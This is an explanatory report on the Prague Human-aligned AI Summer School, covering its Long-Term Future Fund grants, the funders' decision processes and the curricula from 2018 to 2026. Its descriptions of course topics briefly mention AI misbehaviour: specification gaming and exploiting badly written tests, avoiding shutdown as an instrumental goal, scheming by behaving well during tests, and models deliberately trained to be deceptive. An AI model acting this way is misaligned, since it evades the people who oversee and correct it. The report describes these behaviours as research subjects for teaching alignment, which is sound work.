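# Grants for the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague

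## How the school began, 2018 to 2019

The Human-aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) is a four-day course in Prague on technical AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It began in August 2018, and its organisers scheduled a sixth edition for July 2026. It consists of lectures, smaller workshops, expert panels and time for informal discussion. According to Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an event listing for a later edition, the school teaches approaches and frameworks more than the latest research results. Attendees need to understand deep learning and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) beforehand. The school is meant mainly for doctoral students, talented undergraduates and researchers who want to learn about alignment, including some who work outside universities.

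The earliest grant on record for the school is $21,000 for its second year, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) payout report *November 2018* (2018). The LTFF supports work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential, mostly concerning AI. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. The LTFF later gave the school three larger grants of $110,000 in 2022, $160,000 in 2024 and $115,000 in 2025.

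The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA), a non-profit, organised the first school and received the 2022 grant. The two later grants went to Epistea, another Czech non-profit. Epistea was already running events in 2019, when it held the *Epistea Summer Experiment*, a week-long event in the countryside near Prague on how groups can form accurate beliefs and act on them.

Jan Kulveit applied for the 2018 grant. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism's page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, lists him as the group's organiser. In 2019 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, described him as a Senior Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He now leads the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) research group at the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague,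 according to PAIR, a summer camp he directed in 2023 and 2024.

### CZEA's plan for 2018

The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) was less than two years old when it proposed the school. Members of the local community around LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, had started it in the second half of 2016. Its strategy for 2018 included a "Summer School of AGI Safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that could match people across most intellectual work. CZEA argued that the field was young and had few institutions, so most beginners had to learn the basics "without textbooks or teachers". A school could get people with a general quantitative education, in mathematics, computer science or philosophy, into research sooner. CZEA expected the school would probably be its biggest research initiative of the year.

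The main argument for Prague was its low wages. Effective altruists in Britain and America often practised "earning to give", taking well-paid jobs to donate much of their salaries. Low Czech salaries made that a poor option, but they also made it cheap to hire people for projects. CZEA estimated that a very good PhD in mathematics or computer science might earn as little as €800 a month. Conferences cost much less than in Berlin or London, many British airports had flights to Prague, and much of Germany was within four or five hours by road. These arguments are plausible, but the strategy document contains no cost comparison for an actual event and leaves a fuller quantitative assessment for later.

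CZEA had some experience running events. Its first big project, the conference EAGxPrague 2016, drew 122 participants, and the association grew from three founders to 15 members while organising it. In 2017 it handled the logistics for two CFAR workshops with 60 participants from many countries. This experience was in hosting events rather than teaching alignment, so the school would need teachers from elsewhere.

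In its strategy for 2018, CZEA put community building ahead of direct projects. It reasoned that ten years of modest but steady work would do more good than one large donation followed by collapse. It still wanted to do some direct work, to gain contacts and skills and to show that it was more than a debating club. It was fairly sure it could fund its basic activities but less sure about the school, which would depend on members' time and on finding funds.

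CZEA estimated that all its 2018 projects would cost CZK 500,000, about $23,000 at the time, and need the equivalent of three full-time staff. Its strategy gives no separate figure for the school. Split among three people for a year, CZK 500,000 is less than €550 a month each, below even the low salary CZEA quoted for a PhD, and leaves nothing for venues or travel. CZEA must have been relying on volunteers and on outside money, such as the foreign grant that already paid for a full-time coordinator.

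### The first school, August 2018

The first school ran from 2 to 5 August 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) reported that its researcher Daniel Filan spoke there to about 30 students and sat on a panel. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, by the attendee Michaël Trazzi (2018), is the fullest account. Trazzi reconstructed about 15 hours of talks from memory within a week of the school's end, and warned that the summary was incomplete and might misrepresent some of the content. But Filan gave feedback on it, and it agrees with CHAI's list of what he taught.

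Filan covered value learning, or how a machine might infer what people want from their behaviour. The main technique was inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Filan compared two approaches. The Bayesian approach updates a probability for each candidate reward, but this requires solving a full planning problem for each one, which takes too much computation in practice. The maximum-entropy approach assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward, and is easier to approximate.

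He also gave reasons not to do value learning at all. The results depend heavily on the assumed model of human rationality, and the true reward may not be among the candidates. It can even be unclear what counts as an action. In a football match, it could be a kick, a pass or a whole attack. People may also change their behaviour when they know a machine is learning from them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning accounts for this by treating the human and the machine as two players who are both scored by the human's reward, which gives the human a reason to teach the machine.

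Abram Demski spoke on agent foundations, the theory of what an ideal reasoner would be and how it should decide. One of his talks was about two sets of axioms for decision theory. An agent's beliefs can be cleanly separated from its desires in Leonard Savage's system, but may not be separable in the Jeffrey–Bolker system, where different pairings of probability and utility can produce the same preferences. Trazzi thought this challenged designs for agents that learn by Bayesian updating, but admitted being confused about it, and several other people asked Demski afterwards what the talk had meant. A second, more general talk covered the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

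Daniel Braun's talk on bounded rationality presented a framework in which the effort of narrowing a set of options down to a choice is proportional to the information gained. Picking one option out of eight therefore takes three times as much effort as picking one out of two. A bounded agent weighs that effort against the benefit of a better choice. This is relevant to alignment because a machine that infers people's wishes from their behaviour has to allow for people who lacked the time or information to choose well.

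Victoria Krakovna's subject was side effects, the damage a system does while pursuing its goal because its instructions don't forbid it. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so researchers look for a general penalty to subtract from the reward. The penalty should apply to disruption the task did not require, exclude changes that would have happened anyway, and be largest for irreversible changes.

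One candidate penalizes the agent for any difference from an "inaction baseline", the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. This goes wrong when doing nothing would let something break. Suppose a vase is riding along a conveyor belt towards the edge, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it counts as a difference. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then smashing the vase. Penalizing every irreversible change instead would punish the agent for breakages it didn't cause.

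Krakovna's answer, relative reachability, looks at which states of the world the agent can still get to. Write R(x, s) for how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty is then:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

Only losses count, because the formula turns any gain into zero. In a toy world with two states, "vase whole" and "vase broken", the agent can reach both states from "whole" but only "broken" from "broken". If the vase would have stayed whole by default and the agent knocks it over, the reachability of "whole" drops from 1 to 0 while that of "broken" stays at 1, and the penalty is one half. On the conveyor belt, the baseline is "broken", so the reachability of "whole" starts at 0 and the rescue raises it to 1. The penalty for this gain is zero. Smashing the vase afterwards would not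 lower the penalty, so the agent no longer has a perverse incentive to do it.

The method led to safe behaviour in small simulated worlds, one with a conveyor belt and one modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Trazzi recorded that it was still an open question how exactly to compute the baseline, and how well the idea would work for AGI. The baseline is what would have happened without the agent, which is obvious in a world of two states, but somebody has to predict it outside a simulation.

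A listener with no background in reinforcement learning or probability would have been unable to follow most of these talks, so the beginners in CZEA's plan were evidently people who were new to alignment but already knew some mathematics.

No grant for this first school is on public record. The LTFF's only payouts up to that summer, in March 2017 and July 2018, went to other organisations. The school had some kind of university backing, which may have meant rooms or the use of the university's name rather than money.

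### The AI Safety Camp

The AI Safety Camp, a separate event, took place in Prague from 4 to 14 October 2018. CZEA helped to run it, and its organisers and participants overlapped substantially with the school's, so the two are easy to confuse. Linda Linsefors had the idea for the camp in late 2017 while looking for research collaborators, and five teams attended the first one, which lasted ten days, in Gran Canaria in spring 2018.

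The camp's founders wanted participants who already accepted the case for alignment research, and they warned that converting outsiders was a separate project that would not mix well with theirs. For the Prague camp, participants joined groups of three to five, prepared online for seven weeks, and then worked together towards a paper, a substantial blog post or a code repository. The school worked like an academic summer school, with talks by senior researchers, coffee breaks and little time for anyone's own research. Both formats addressed a shortage of experts with time to train newcomers. At the school, one expert taught many people at once. The camp had no teachers, so participants taught each other and consulted advisers when they could. Advisers were hard to reach the first time because many senior researchers were slow to answer emails.

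The camp's money was separate too. The Gran Canaria camp received €13,614 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian alignment organisation), Greg Colbourn, and Lotta and Claes Linsefors, and it cost €11,572. Linsefors and her co-author reported that the organisers passed the unspent part to CZEA for the October camp. CZEA also applied for a grant for the camp from EA Grants, a programme for small projects. So in the summer of the first school, CZEA was holding and seeking money for a different AI safety event in Prague, the camp. The LTFF gave the camp its own grants of $25,000 in April 2019 and $41,000 that August.

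### The second school, 2019

Kulveit asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $21,000 for the second school, in the summer of 2019. The fund granted the full amount and paid it to CZEA. It described the aim as familiarising potential researchers with interesting technical problems in AI safety. That year, the organiser of a beginners' AI safety workshop in Blackpool, England, recommended the Prague school to anyone who wanted something more advanced.

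The fund briefly explained that the first school appeared to have gone well, judging by public materials and what some of its members knew privately about participants and their experiences. It believed that this kind of education was valuable when the intellectual content, participants and logistics were good, and it was confident that this school would meet that standard. The fund cited no evidence about whether the first attendees had gone on to do alignment research, though little such evidence could have existed less than four months after the school.

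The Long-Term Future Fund also decided in a hurry, to fit the round in before the end-of-year giving season. More than 50 smaller projects applied. The fund had about $120,000 available but spent only $95,500, because it lacked the time to evaluate many applications that looked promising. This gave a clear advantage to any project whose organisers and participants the fund's members already knew. Because the fund had money left over, the grant is weak evidence of how it would have ranked the school if it had had less to give.

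If about as many people attended the second school as the first, the grant was about $700 per person, though the request may not have covered every cost. The grant was nearly as much as CZEA had estimated a year earlier for its whole programme of projects. The next LTFF grant for the school, in 2022, was more than five times as large.

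## The three Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025 the LTFF gave $385,000 for three editions of the school. The primary record is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 by the LTFF and its sister funds. The one-line description of each grant for the school includes a number of participants, which the table lists as planned places because actual attendance may have differed.

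| School | Date of grant | Recipient | Amount | Planned places | Grant per planned place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (2022) | July 2022 | CZEA | $110,000 | 150 | $733 |
| Fourth (2024) | January 2024 | Epistea | $160,000 | 130 | $1,231 |
| Fifth (2025) | April 2025 | Epistea | $115,000 | 120 | $958 |
| All three | | | $385,000 | 400 | $963 |

The fund's records give different names and dates for the 2022 grant. *April 2023*, the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), names Tomáš Gavenčiak as the applicant and dates the decision to March 2022. The database lists CZEA as the recipient and July as the date. Most likely, Gavenčiak applied on behalf of CZEA, and the fund approved the grant in March and completed the paperwork or the payment in July.

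The change of recipient after 2022 probably reflects who was handling the school's administration. Epistea's *Announcing a new organization* lists the school among the projects Epistea supports. Epistea offers such projects staff, operations and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established non-profit receives and manages money for a project. Epistea also supports Kulveit's research group, ACS. The $385,000 excludes any general grants to Epistea or ACS because nothing ties that money to the school.

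The last column of the table shows the grant per attendee, not the full cost of teaching one person. The full cost was higher if attendees paid fees, other donors contributed, or Epistea provided staff whom the grant didn't cover. If 100 people had come in 2025 instead of 120, the grant would have come to $1,150 each. The descriptions contain no budgets, so the figures can't be adjusted for any of this. The organisers had at least some other money to hand out, or some left over. In late June 2025, less than a month before the fifth Human-Aligned AI Summer School, they still had room for more participants and advertised "some additional funding for financial support", without naming its source.

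The grant per planned place rose by 68% between 2022 and 2024, then fell by 22% in 2025. The location may be one reason. The 2024 grant was for a school in "Prague/Vienna", which suggests that the organisers had not yet chosen a city when they applied. They later announced that this school, the fourth, would be in Prague, but they may have budgeted for Vienna, which is more expensive. Higher prices or less money from other sources would also have raised the grant per place.

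### The fund's finances

The fund approved the 2022 grant when it was spending more freely than it later did. From January 2022 to April 2023, it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants and accepted 37.4% of applications. The school received about 0.9% of that money. Its grant was three times the average of about $37,000, and only about 20 of the publicly listed grants in the period were larger. Most of the other grants paid individuals to study or do research for a few months. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

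*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) explained how the Long-Term Future Fund chooses which applications to support. A fund manager scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold called the funding bar. The bar moves with the money available. It was 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and projects concerned with the long-term future lost a major source of funding. The fund then raised the bar to 2.5. Bergal and colleagues estimated that, with the higher bar, the fund would have rejected 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. The fund has not published the school's score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the school's 2022 grant was among them.

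Applications were increasing at the same time, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly one month's spending. It put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the applications that had cleared the bar, and by August it had raised the bar again, to 2.9. EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) appealed for about $2.7 million to cover the next six months, when the fund expected only $720,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and donors used up the whole offer. The next payout report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024), says the bar peaked around September 2023 and then fell to roughly its level of early 2023.

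The fund made its 2024 grant to the school during this recovery. In the 11 months that report covers, the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants and accepted 19.3% of applications, about half the earlier rate. Its average monthly spending fell from about $760,000 to $490,000. The school's $160,000 was about 3% of the total paid out and more than four times the average grant.

The exact bar in January 2024 is not public, but the fund's spending gives some idea of it. In August 2023 the fund estimated it would need about $5 million every six months to support everything above a bar of 2.5. It actually paid out about $2.9 million per six months. If applications were about as good as before, the bar must have been above 2.5 for much of the period. The school therefore probably had to meet a higher standard in 2024 than in 2022, while asking for more money for fewer people. This makes the 2024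 grant the strongest sign of the three that the fund valued the school.

Less is known about the fund's position in April 2025, because there is no published total for that year to compare with the $115,000 grant. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over its whole life, from 2017 to 2026. The school's four grants, including the $21,000 from 2018, make up about 1.2% of that amount.

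A few months before the 2025 grant, the fund described its priorities in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* (2024). Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, argued that it needed well over $1 million a year to do its job. Most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they would not have considered an event the size of the school. Zhang also expected the fund to make fewer grants to people just starting a career change, partly because structured courses and mentoring programmes had begun to serve them. It would put more money into people who were in mid-career or already had some training. The school takes both talented students and working researchers, so this shift did not clearly help or hurt its case.

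### How the managers decided

The fund has not published its reasons for any of the three grants. Bergal and colleagues wrote at length about 15 of the 327 grants in their report and gave the school a single row in a table. Zhang and colleagues discussed six grants, none of them to the school. This was normal at the time. Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that she had stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. In 2018, by contrast, the fund had written a short justification for the $21,000 grant.

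The managers have described their general method. Each application went to one manager, who investigated it and proposed a score. By 2023, that was often the only manager who looked at it, with the chair as a second reader. Nearly all the managers had other jobs and generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. They tried to score precisely only when an application was close to the bar, since they just needed to know whether it would pass.

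Explicit cost-effectiveness estimates were uncommon. One manager guessed that colleagues made them for 5 to 20% of grants. Another preferred to compare an application with a "break-even" grant, one only just worth making, by imagining multiples of each that cost the same in total and asking which set would do more good.

In *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), the Long-Term Future Fund described lightly fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One requested $50,000 for a year of AI safety community-building in Southeast Asia. The fictional applicants had increased their active membership from 20 to more than 250 and turned 45% of first contacts into lasting involvement, but the project was still borderline. The 2025 school cost the fund $115,000, so a fund manager might compare ten such schools with 23 such projects, since either set would cost $1.15 million.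 The manager would need to know how many attendees went on to do something different because of the school. No one has published the fund's estimate of that number, if it made one.

When managers disagreed, strong support from one of them could be enough for a grant to be approved. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering the field. The manager in charge strongly supported it, but two others who had studied it in detail doubted that it met the bar, partly because the group seemed to be taking on too many projects. The fund put the grant to a vote, and it passed. The fund generally leans towards making a grant when one manager is very excited and the rest are neutral. The theory is that a few outstanding successes will account for most of the good the fund does, and that one person's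 excitement predicts those better than mild approval from everybody.

The scoring system can let one enthusiastic manager get a grant approved. If one manager gives an application 5 and two others each give it 1.5, the average is 2.67, which passes at a bar of 2.5 and fails at 2.9. A higher bar makes this kind of approval harder but doesn't rule it out. The school could have won its grants through broad agreement or because a single manager was keen on it.

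Familiarity may have helped as well. A former manager, responding to Bergal, wrote that the fund's managers had so little time that they relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. The manager said this made known applicants much more likely to get money and promising people outside effective altruism easier to miss, and that new organisations with large budgets took especially long to evaluate. By 2022 the school had an advantage on both counts, because the fund had already supported it and some of the fund's members had known its participants since 2018. The grants may therefore reflect trust in the organisers more than a fresh investigation each time. That trust had some basis, since the organisers had already run two schools.

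### Other events the fund supported

The fund did explain some of its grants for other events, and its explanations give an idea of what its managers looked for. In February 2023 it approved $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan. The organisers were Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment, and Araya, a Japanese AI company. They planned to invite about 40 people. Half would be alignment researchers from Britain and America, and the other half would be AI researchers, many of whom led laboratories or held senior technical jobs.

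Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application, had seen very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia. He hoped the workshop would persuade talented researchers to work on AI safety and lead to collaborations. He approved of the foreign guests on the invitation list but didn't know the Japanese field well enough to judge the others. He trusted Conjecture to run the event competently.

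Parikh also had serious reservations. He questioned the integrity and judgement of Conjecture's chief executive and worried that the workshop would increase the company's influence. He was also unsure how much difference the grant would make. An organisation with flexible funds can ask a donor to pay for its most attractive project, which it would have run anyway, and spend the money it saves on something worse. Because of these concerns, Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he didn't consider the figure reliable. He still approved it. Conjecture later told him that some of the Japanese attendees were thinking of starting an alignment organisation.

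The second event was a retreat for winners of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, which the Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022. Entrants proposed ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows. Bergal found the case for the grant "pretty straightforward" because the winners had already shown unusual promise and she believed that retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved in alignment, especially when they could meet professional researchers. She recorded no reservations. The write-up gives the amount as $54,543, but the same report's highlights and grant list give $72,000.

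Bergal's argument about retreats also applies to the school, since attendees spend four days with working researchers. Her argument about selection applies less, because the contest winners had produced original ideas about an open problem, while the school's applicants only have to show that they could benefit from the teaching. Parikh's worry about flexible funds would apply if Epistea or CZEA could have paid for the school themselves. That seems unlikely for CZEA, which in 2018 was unsure whether it could fund the first school, but it is harder to judge for Epistea, which had several other projects.

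The school was much cheaper per head than the workshop in Japan. At 40 people, the workshop cost the fund about $1,820 each, or $910 per person per day. The school's grants came to between $183 and $308 per planned place per day. The difference fits CZEA's old argument that Prague is a cheap place for events, but flights would account for some of it, since about half the guests in Japan were coming from Britain or America.

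These figures are a poor measure of value, partly because grants cover different shares of the cost of different kinds of event. In February 2023 the fund gave $2,540 for a retreat of two or three days on enhancing the human mind, with 20 to 30 participants. That is at most $127 a head, far less than for the school, perhaps because participants or other donors paid for most of the retreat. Matthew Gray, another manager, supported a $10,000 research retreat on decision theory partly because the fund had to pay only for travel and housing. The effects of events also differ. An expensive workshop that persuaded one head of a laboratory to change direction could be a better use of money than a cheap course for people who were going to enter the field anyway.

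### The 2026 school and the end of the fund

The LTFF's latest public grant for the school was for the fifth edition. The call for applications to the sixth, in 2026, mentions neither a funder nor a fee, so it is not clear who paid for that edition.

The fund will not pay for many more of the schools, because its managers announced in August 2026, a month after the scheduled dates of the sixth school, that they were shutting it down. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gave several reasons. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes for research, career changes and training. The managers also had other work that they considered more valuable. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal difficulties for the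 Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money is to go to existing applicants and similar projects. The managers plan to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors consider the same applications. About $0.9 million more goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team.

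The school's organisers could apply to the successor fund for a seventh edition. The fund supports training and other efforts to build the field, and it expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. The 2022 and 2025 grants were within that range, but the 2024 grant was not. However, the fund intends to concentrate on new organisations and new projects at existing ones, so a school that has been running since 2018 is a less obvious fit.

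## The schools of 2022 to 2026 and what attendees did next

After the second school in 2019, the next three took place in August 2022, July 2024 and July 2025, and the organisers scheduled the sixth for July 2026. The format stayed much the same. Many of the talks in 2018 were about idealised agents or small simulated worlds, but by 2024 much of the programme was about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

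The organisers keep an archive of recordings from past schools, but they don't appear to have published attendance figures for any of these editions. The closest available figures are the planned places in the grant descriptions, which ranged from 120 to 150. Longterm Wiki's *Organizing the fifth Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS)* labels the 2025 grant, for 120 participants, "confirmed". That label comes from an automatic comparison with grant data, so it isn't evidence of how many people came.

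### The third school, August 2022

The third school ran from 4 to 7 August 2022. *prg.ai newsletter #25* (2022), from an organisation that promotes AI in Prague, listed it among summer events and included a call for student volunteers to prepare the venues and help with logistics. The pandemic may explain the long gap before this school, since two other Prague events, a summer school on teams of robots and an amateur robotics competition, were also returning that year after breaks caused by COVID-19.

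The organisers specifically invited researchers from other disciplines, such as evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics. Privacy Salon's undated event listing includes the same invitation, so it is very probably for this edition. The listing gives the venue as the Center for Theoretical Study, where Kulveit's research group, ACS, is based. Neither notice lists any speakers.

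Besides machine learning, the listing recommends a basic grasp of the alignment problem and of three concepts. Specification gaming is when a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a simulated racing boat that circles endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. Instrumental goals help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring money or avoiding being switched off. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Few biologists would have had all this background, so the invitation probably widened the range of attendees' subjects more than it increased the number of applicants.

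### The fourth school, July 2024

The fourth school ran in Prague from 17 to 20 July 2024 and had six main topics. The first was an overview of the alignment problem, and the second was how developers align large language models and where their methods fall short.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model. It treats changes in the language model's own probabilities as a prediction of what people prefer:

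chance that people prefer A to B = σ(β × [log(new(A)/old(A)) − log(new(B)/old(B))])

Here old(A) is the probability that the model would have given answer A before this stage of training, and new(A) is the probability now. The constant β controls how close the model must stay to its old behaviour, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula gives 80%. If people chose A, training adjusts the model to raise this figure. Both methods rely on human judgement, so a model can learn to give answers that flatter people or merely sound right.

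The next two topics covered ways to find out what such training has produced. One was evaluations, which test how a system behaves, for example by checking whether it will help with a dangerous request. The other paired interpretability with the science of deep learning, which studies why training produces the networks it does.

The fifth topic was alignment theory, which aims for a deeper understanding that would also apply to systems unlike today's. It was the part of the 2024 programme closest to Demski's 2018 talks on agent foundations. The sixth was alignment in settings with many people and many AI systems, a particular interest of ACS.

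### The fifth school, July 2025

The fifth school ran from 22 to 25 July 2025. The organisers confirmed ten speakers:

| Speaker | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (remote) | Anthropic |
| Noah Siegel | Google DeepMind |
| Standa Fort | An unnamed start-up; formerly Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Torben Swoboda | KU Leuven and Vlerick Business School |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | University of Texas at Austin |
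| Jan Kulveit | ACS, Charles University |
| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford |
| Gavin Leech | University of Cambridge and Arb Research |
| Vojta Kovarik | Czech Technical University |
| Lewis Hammond | Cooperative AI Foundation and University of Oxford |

Hubinger and Siegel were the only speakers who worked at leading AI companies at the time, and Hubinger spoke by video. Most of the others had university posts. Attendees would have had few chances to meet speakers from the leading companies, though Fort had worked at two of them.

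The programme had three parts. The first, on technical research, included evaluations and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the exact computations a neural network performs. It also covered scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check. One proposed solution is to have other AI systems point out mistakes in that work. The last technical subject was model organisms of misalignment. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault such as deceptiveness, so that they can study how it arises and test remedies, much as biologists study disease in mice.

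The second part covered strategic questions about how soon powerful AI might arrive, how governments could handle it, and how it might affect the economy. The third covered theories of agency and cooperation, including bounded rationality, which had been Braun's subject in 2018.

In late June the organisers advertised free places and financial support. They said they had already accepted a very strong group but asked for help finding more people, particularly technical students and researchers who might be new to alignment but had a strong background in machine learning, mathematics, computer science or a related field. In 2022 the recommended background had included some knowledge of alignment.

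The empty places a month before the school suggest that the organisers lacked suitable participants more than places. Too few people may have applied. The organisers were admitting people on a rolling basis, so they may also have rejected many applicants as unsuitable, lost some who had accepted, or wanted a different mix of people. Outsiders cannot tell which without the number of applications and the acceptance rate. A larger grant would have helped only if it had paid for finding suitable people or for their travel.

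### The sixth school, July 2026

Anna Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Kovarik and Kulveit announced the sixth school on 20 May 2026, less than eight weeks before it was due to run from 13 to 16 July. They were still confirming speakers and promised a similar standard to previous years. They also expected most places to fill by mid-June, but they said this in an advertisement urging people to apply early, so it is weak evidence that demand had grown since 2025.

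One of the five topics was a review of the classical arguments that AI is dangerous, in light of a decade of evidence. The organisers picked out three ideas. The first is discontinuity, a sudden jump in a system's abilities that leaves people no time to correct its faults. The second is mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers were training it for. Hubinger and four colleagues introduced the term in 2019. The third is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training and tests so that it can pursue hidden aims later.

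These ideas predate current language models, so a student in 2018 could have judged them only as theory. By 2026, students could compare them with actual systems. Such a review is useful to newcomers, who might otherwise accept all the old arguments or dismiss them because one prediction failed.

Another topic was how leading developers train models after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Mid-training continues that process on more carefully chosen material. Character training gives a model a consistent personality and set of values. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. RLVR avoids rewarding answers that only please people, but a model can still exploit a badly written test, another example of specification gaming.

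The organisers planned to cover several ways of understanding the resulting systems, from mechanistic interpretability to LLM psychology, which studies a large language model through its behaviour in conversations and experiments, much as psychologists study people. Researchers can use each approach to check the other. For example, they can look inside the network for signs of a different reason for an answer from the one the model gave.

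Representational alignment, a more theoretical topic, is about whether capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the representations of different AI models are growing more alike as the models improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. If the hypotheses are right, an AI system may already have concepts close to human ones, which would make it easier for developers to specify what they want. Shared concepts would solve only part of the problem, though, because a system can understand a human value without acting on it.

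### Systems of many agents

The fifth topic in 2026 was "complex systems alignment", which is close to the name of Kulveit's research group, Alignment of Complex Systems. According to PAIR, his research includes hierarchical agency and active inference. Hierarchical agency concerns agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of its staff. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent uses both perception and action to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations.

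The programme reflected the group's interests from at least 2024, when the organisers asked what an AI system should be aligned to if many people have a stake in it and many other AI systems are acting at the same time. For example, if two shops each use an AI system to set prices, both systems could do exactly what their owners want and still settle on high prices that leave every customer worse off.

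In 2025 the theme appeared in two of the programme's three parts. The theoretical part included cooperation among many agents, and the strategic part included gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit summarised the argument in an essay that became a podcast episode in February 2025, listed in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of jan kulveit*. He argued that economies, states and cultures serve human interests mostly because people are so useful to them, and that this reason would weaken if AI did most of the work. How much it would weaken is open to dispute, since people also have influence through votes, laws and property, and some of that influence might outlast their usefulness as workers.

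By 2026 the organisers were asking how to align a whole civilisation, including its institutions, after AGI arrives. Their 2022 invitation to evolutionary biologists and experts in statistical mechanics may have been an early sign of this interest, because both fields explain how large-scale patterns come from many small interactions.

Academic summer schools often reflect their organisers' research, and this one gave attendees access to people who were developing the ideas. But newcomers may not be able to tell which subjects are central to the field and which are specialities of the hosts. The hosts' research theme was one of six topics in 2024 and one of five in 2026, so most of the topics in those years came from elsewhere.

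### Evidence on attendees

There is no public, systematic follow-up of attendees from any of the schools. The organisers don't appear to have published a participant survey or a retrospective, and nobody seems to have publicly credited the school with a paper or job. The best evidence that anyone learned anything is still Trazzi's summary of the 2018 talks, which he wrote from memory. He did not show that the school had changed his plans.

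People who attended and also work on AI safety are easier to find. Leonard Bereska, a co-founder of the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, lists the 2024 school on his website among five courses and events he took part in to learn more about AI and AI safety. But he was already committed to the subject. In 2023 he had taken an online AI safety course, managed a local event on existential risk and come second in an AI safety hackathon. The school may have taught him a good deal, but it can't be credited with his involvement in the field.

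To measure the school's effect, an evaluator would have to know what attendees would have done without it. Suppose 120 people attend and 30 of them are working on alignment two years later. If 24 of the 30 would have been doing so anyway, the school added six researchers. A grant of $115,000 then comes to about $19,000 per added researcher. Crediting the school with all 30 would give a misleading figure of about $3,800.

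Even an accurate count of recruits would miss some of the school's effects. A person who would have joined the field anyway might start a year earlier, choose a better problem or meet a future co-author, while a recruit might do work of little value. The school could have made the most difference to the technical newcomers the organisers were looking for in June 2025, since fewer of them would have entered alignment without it. But they may also have been the most likely to return to their previous work.

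Evaluators usually estimate what would have happened without a school by comparing attendees with similar people who didn't attend. If a school has more good applicants than places, the organisers can choose among the borderline ones by lottery and contact those who did and didn't get a place a few years later. This would have been hard in 2025, because places were still free in late June and people rejected by then had presumably fallen short of the standard. The organisers could instead have compared attendees with accepted applicants who couldn't come. That comparison would be less reliable, because those who dropped out may have been less keen than those who came.

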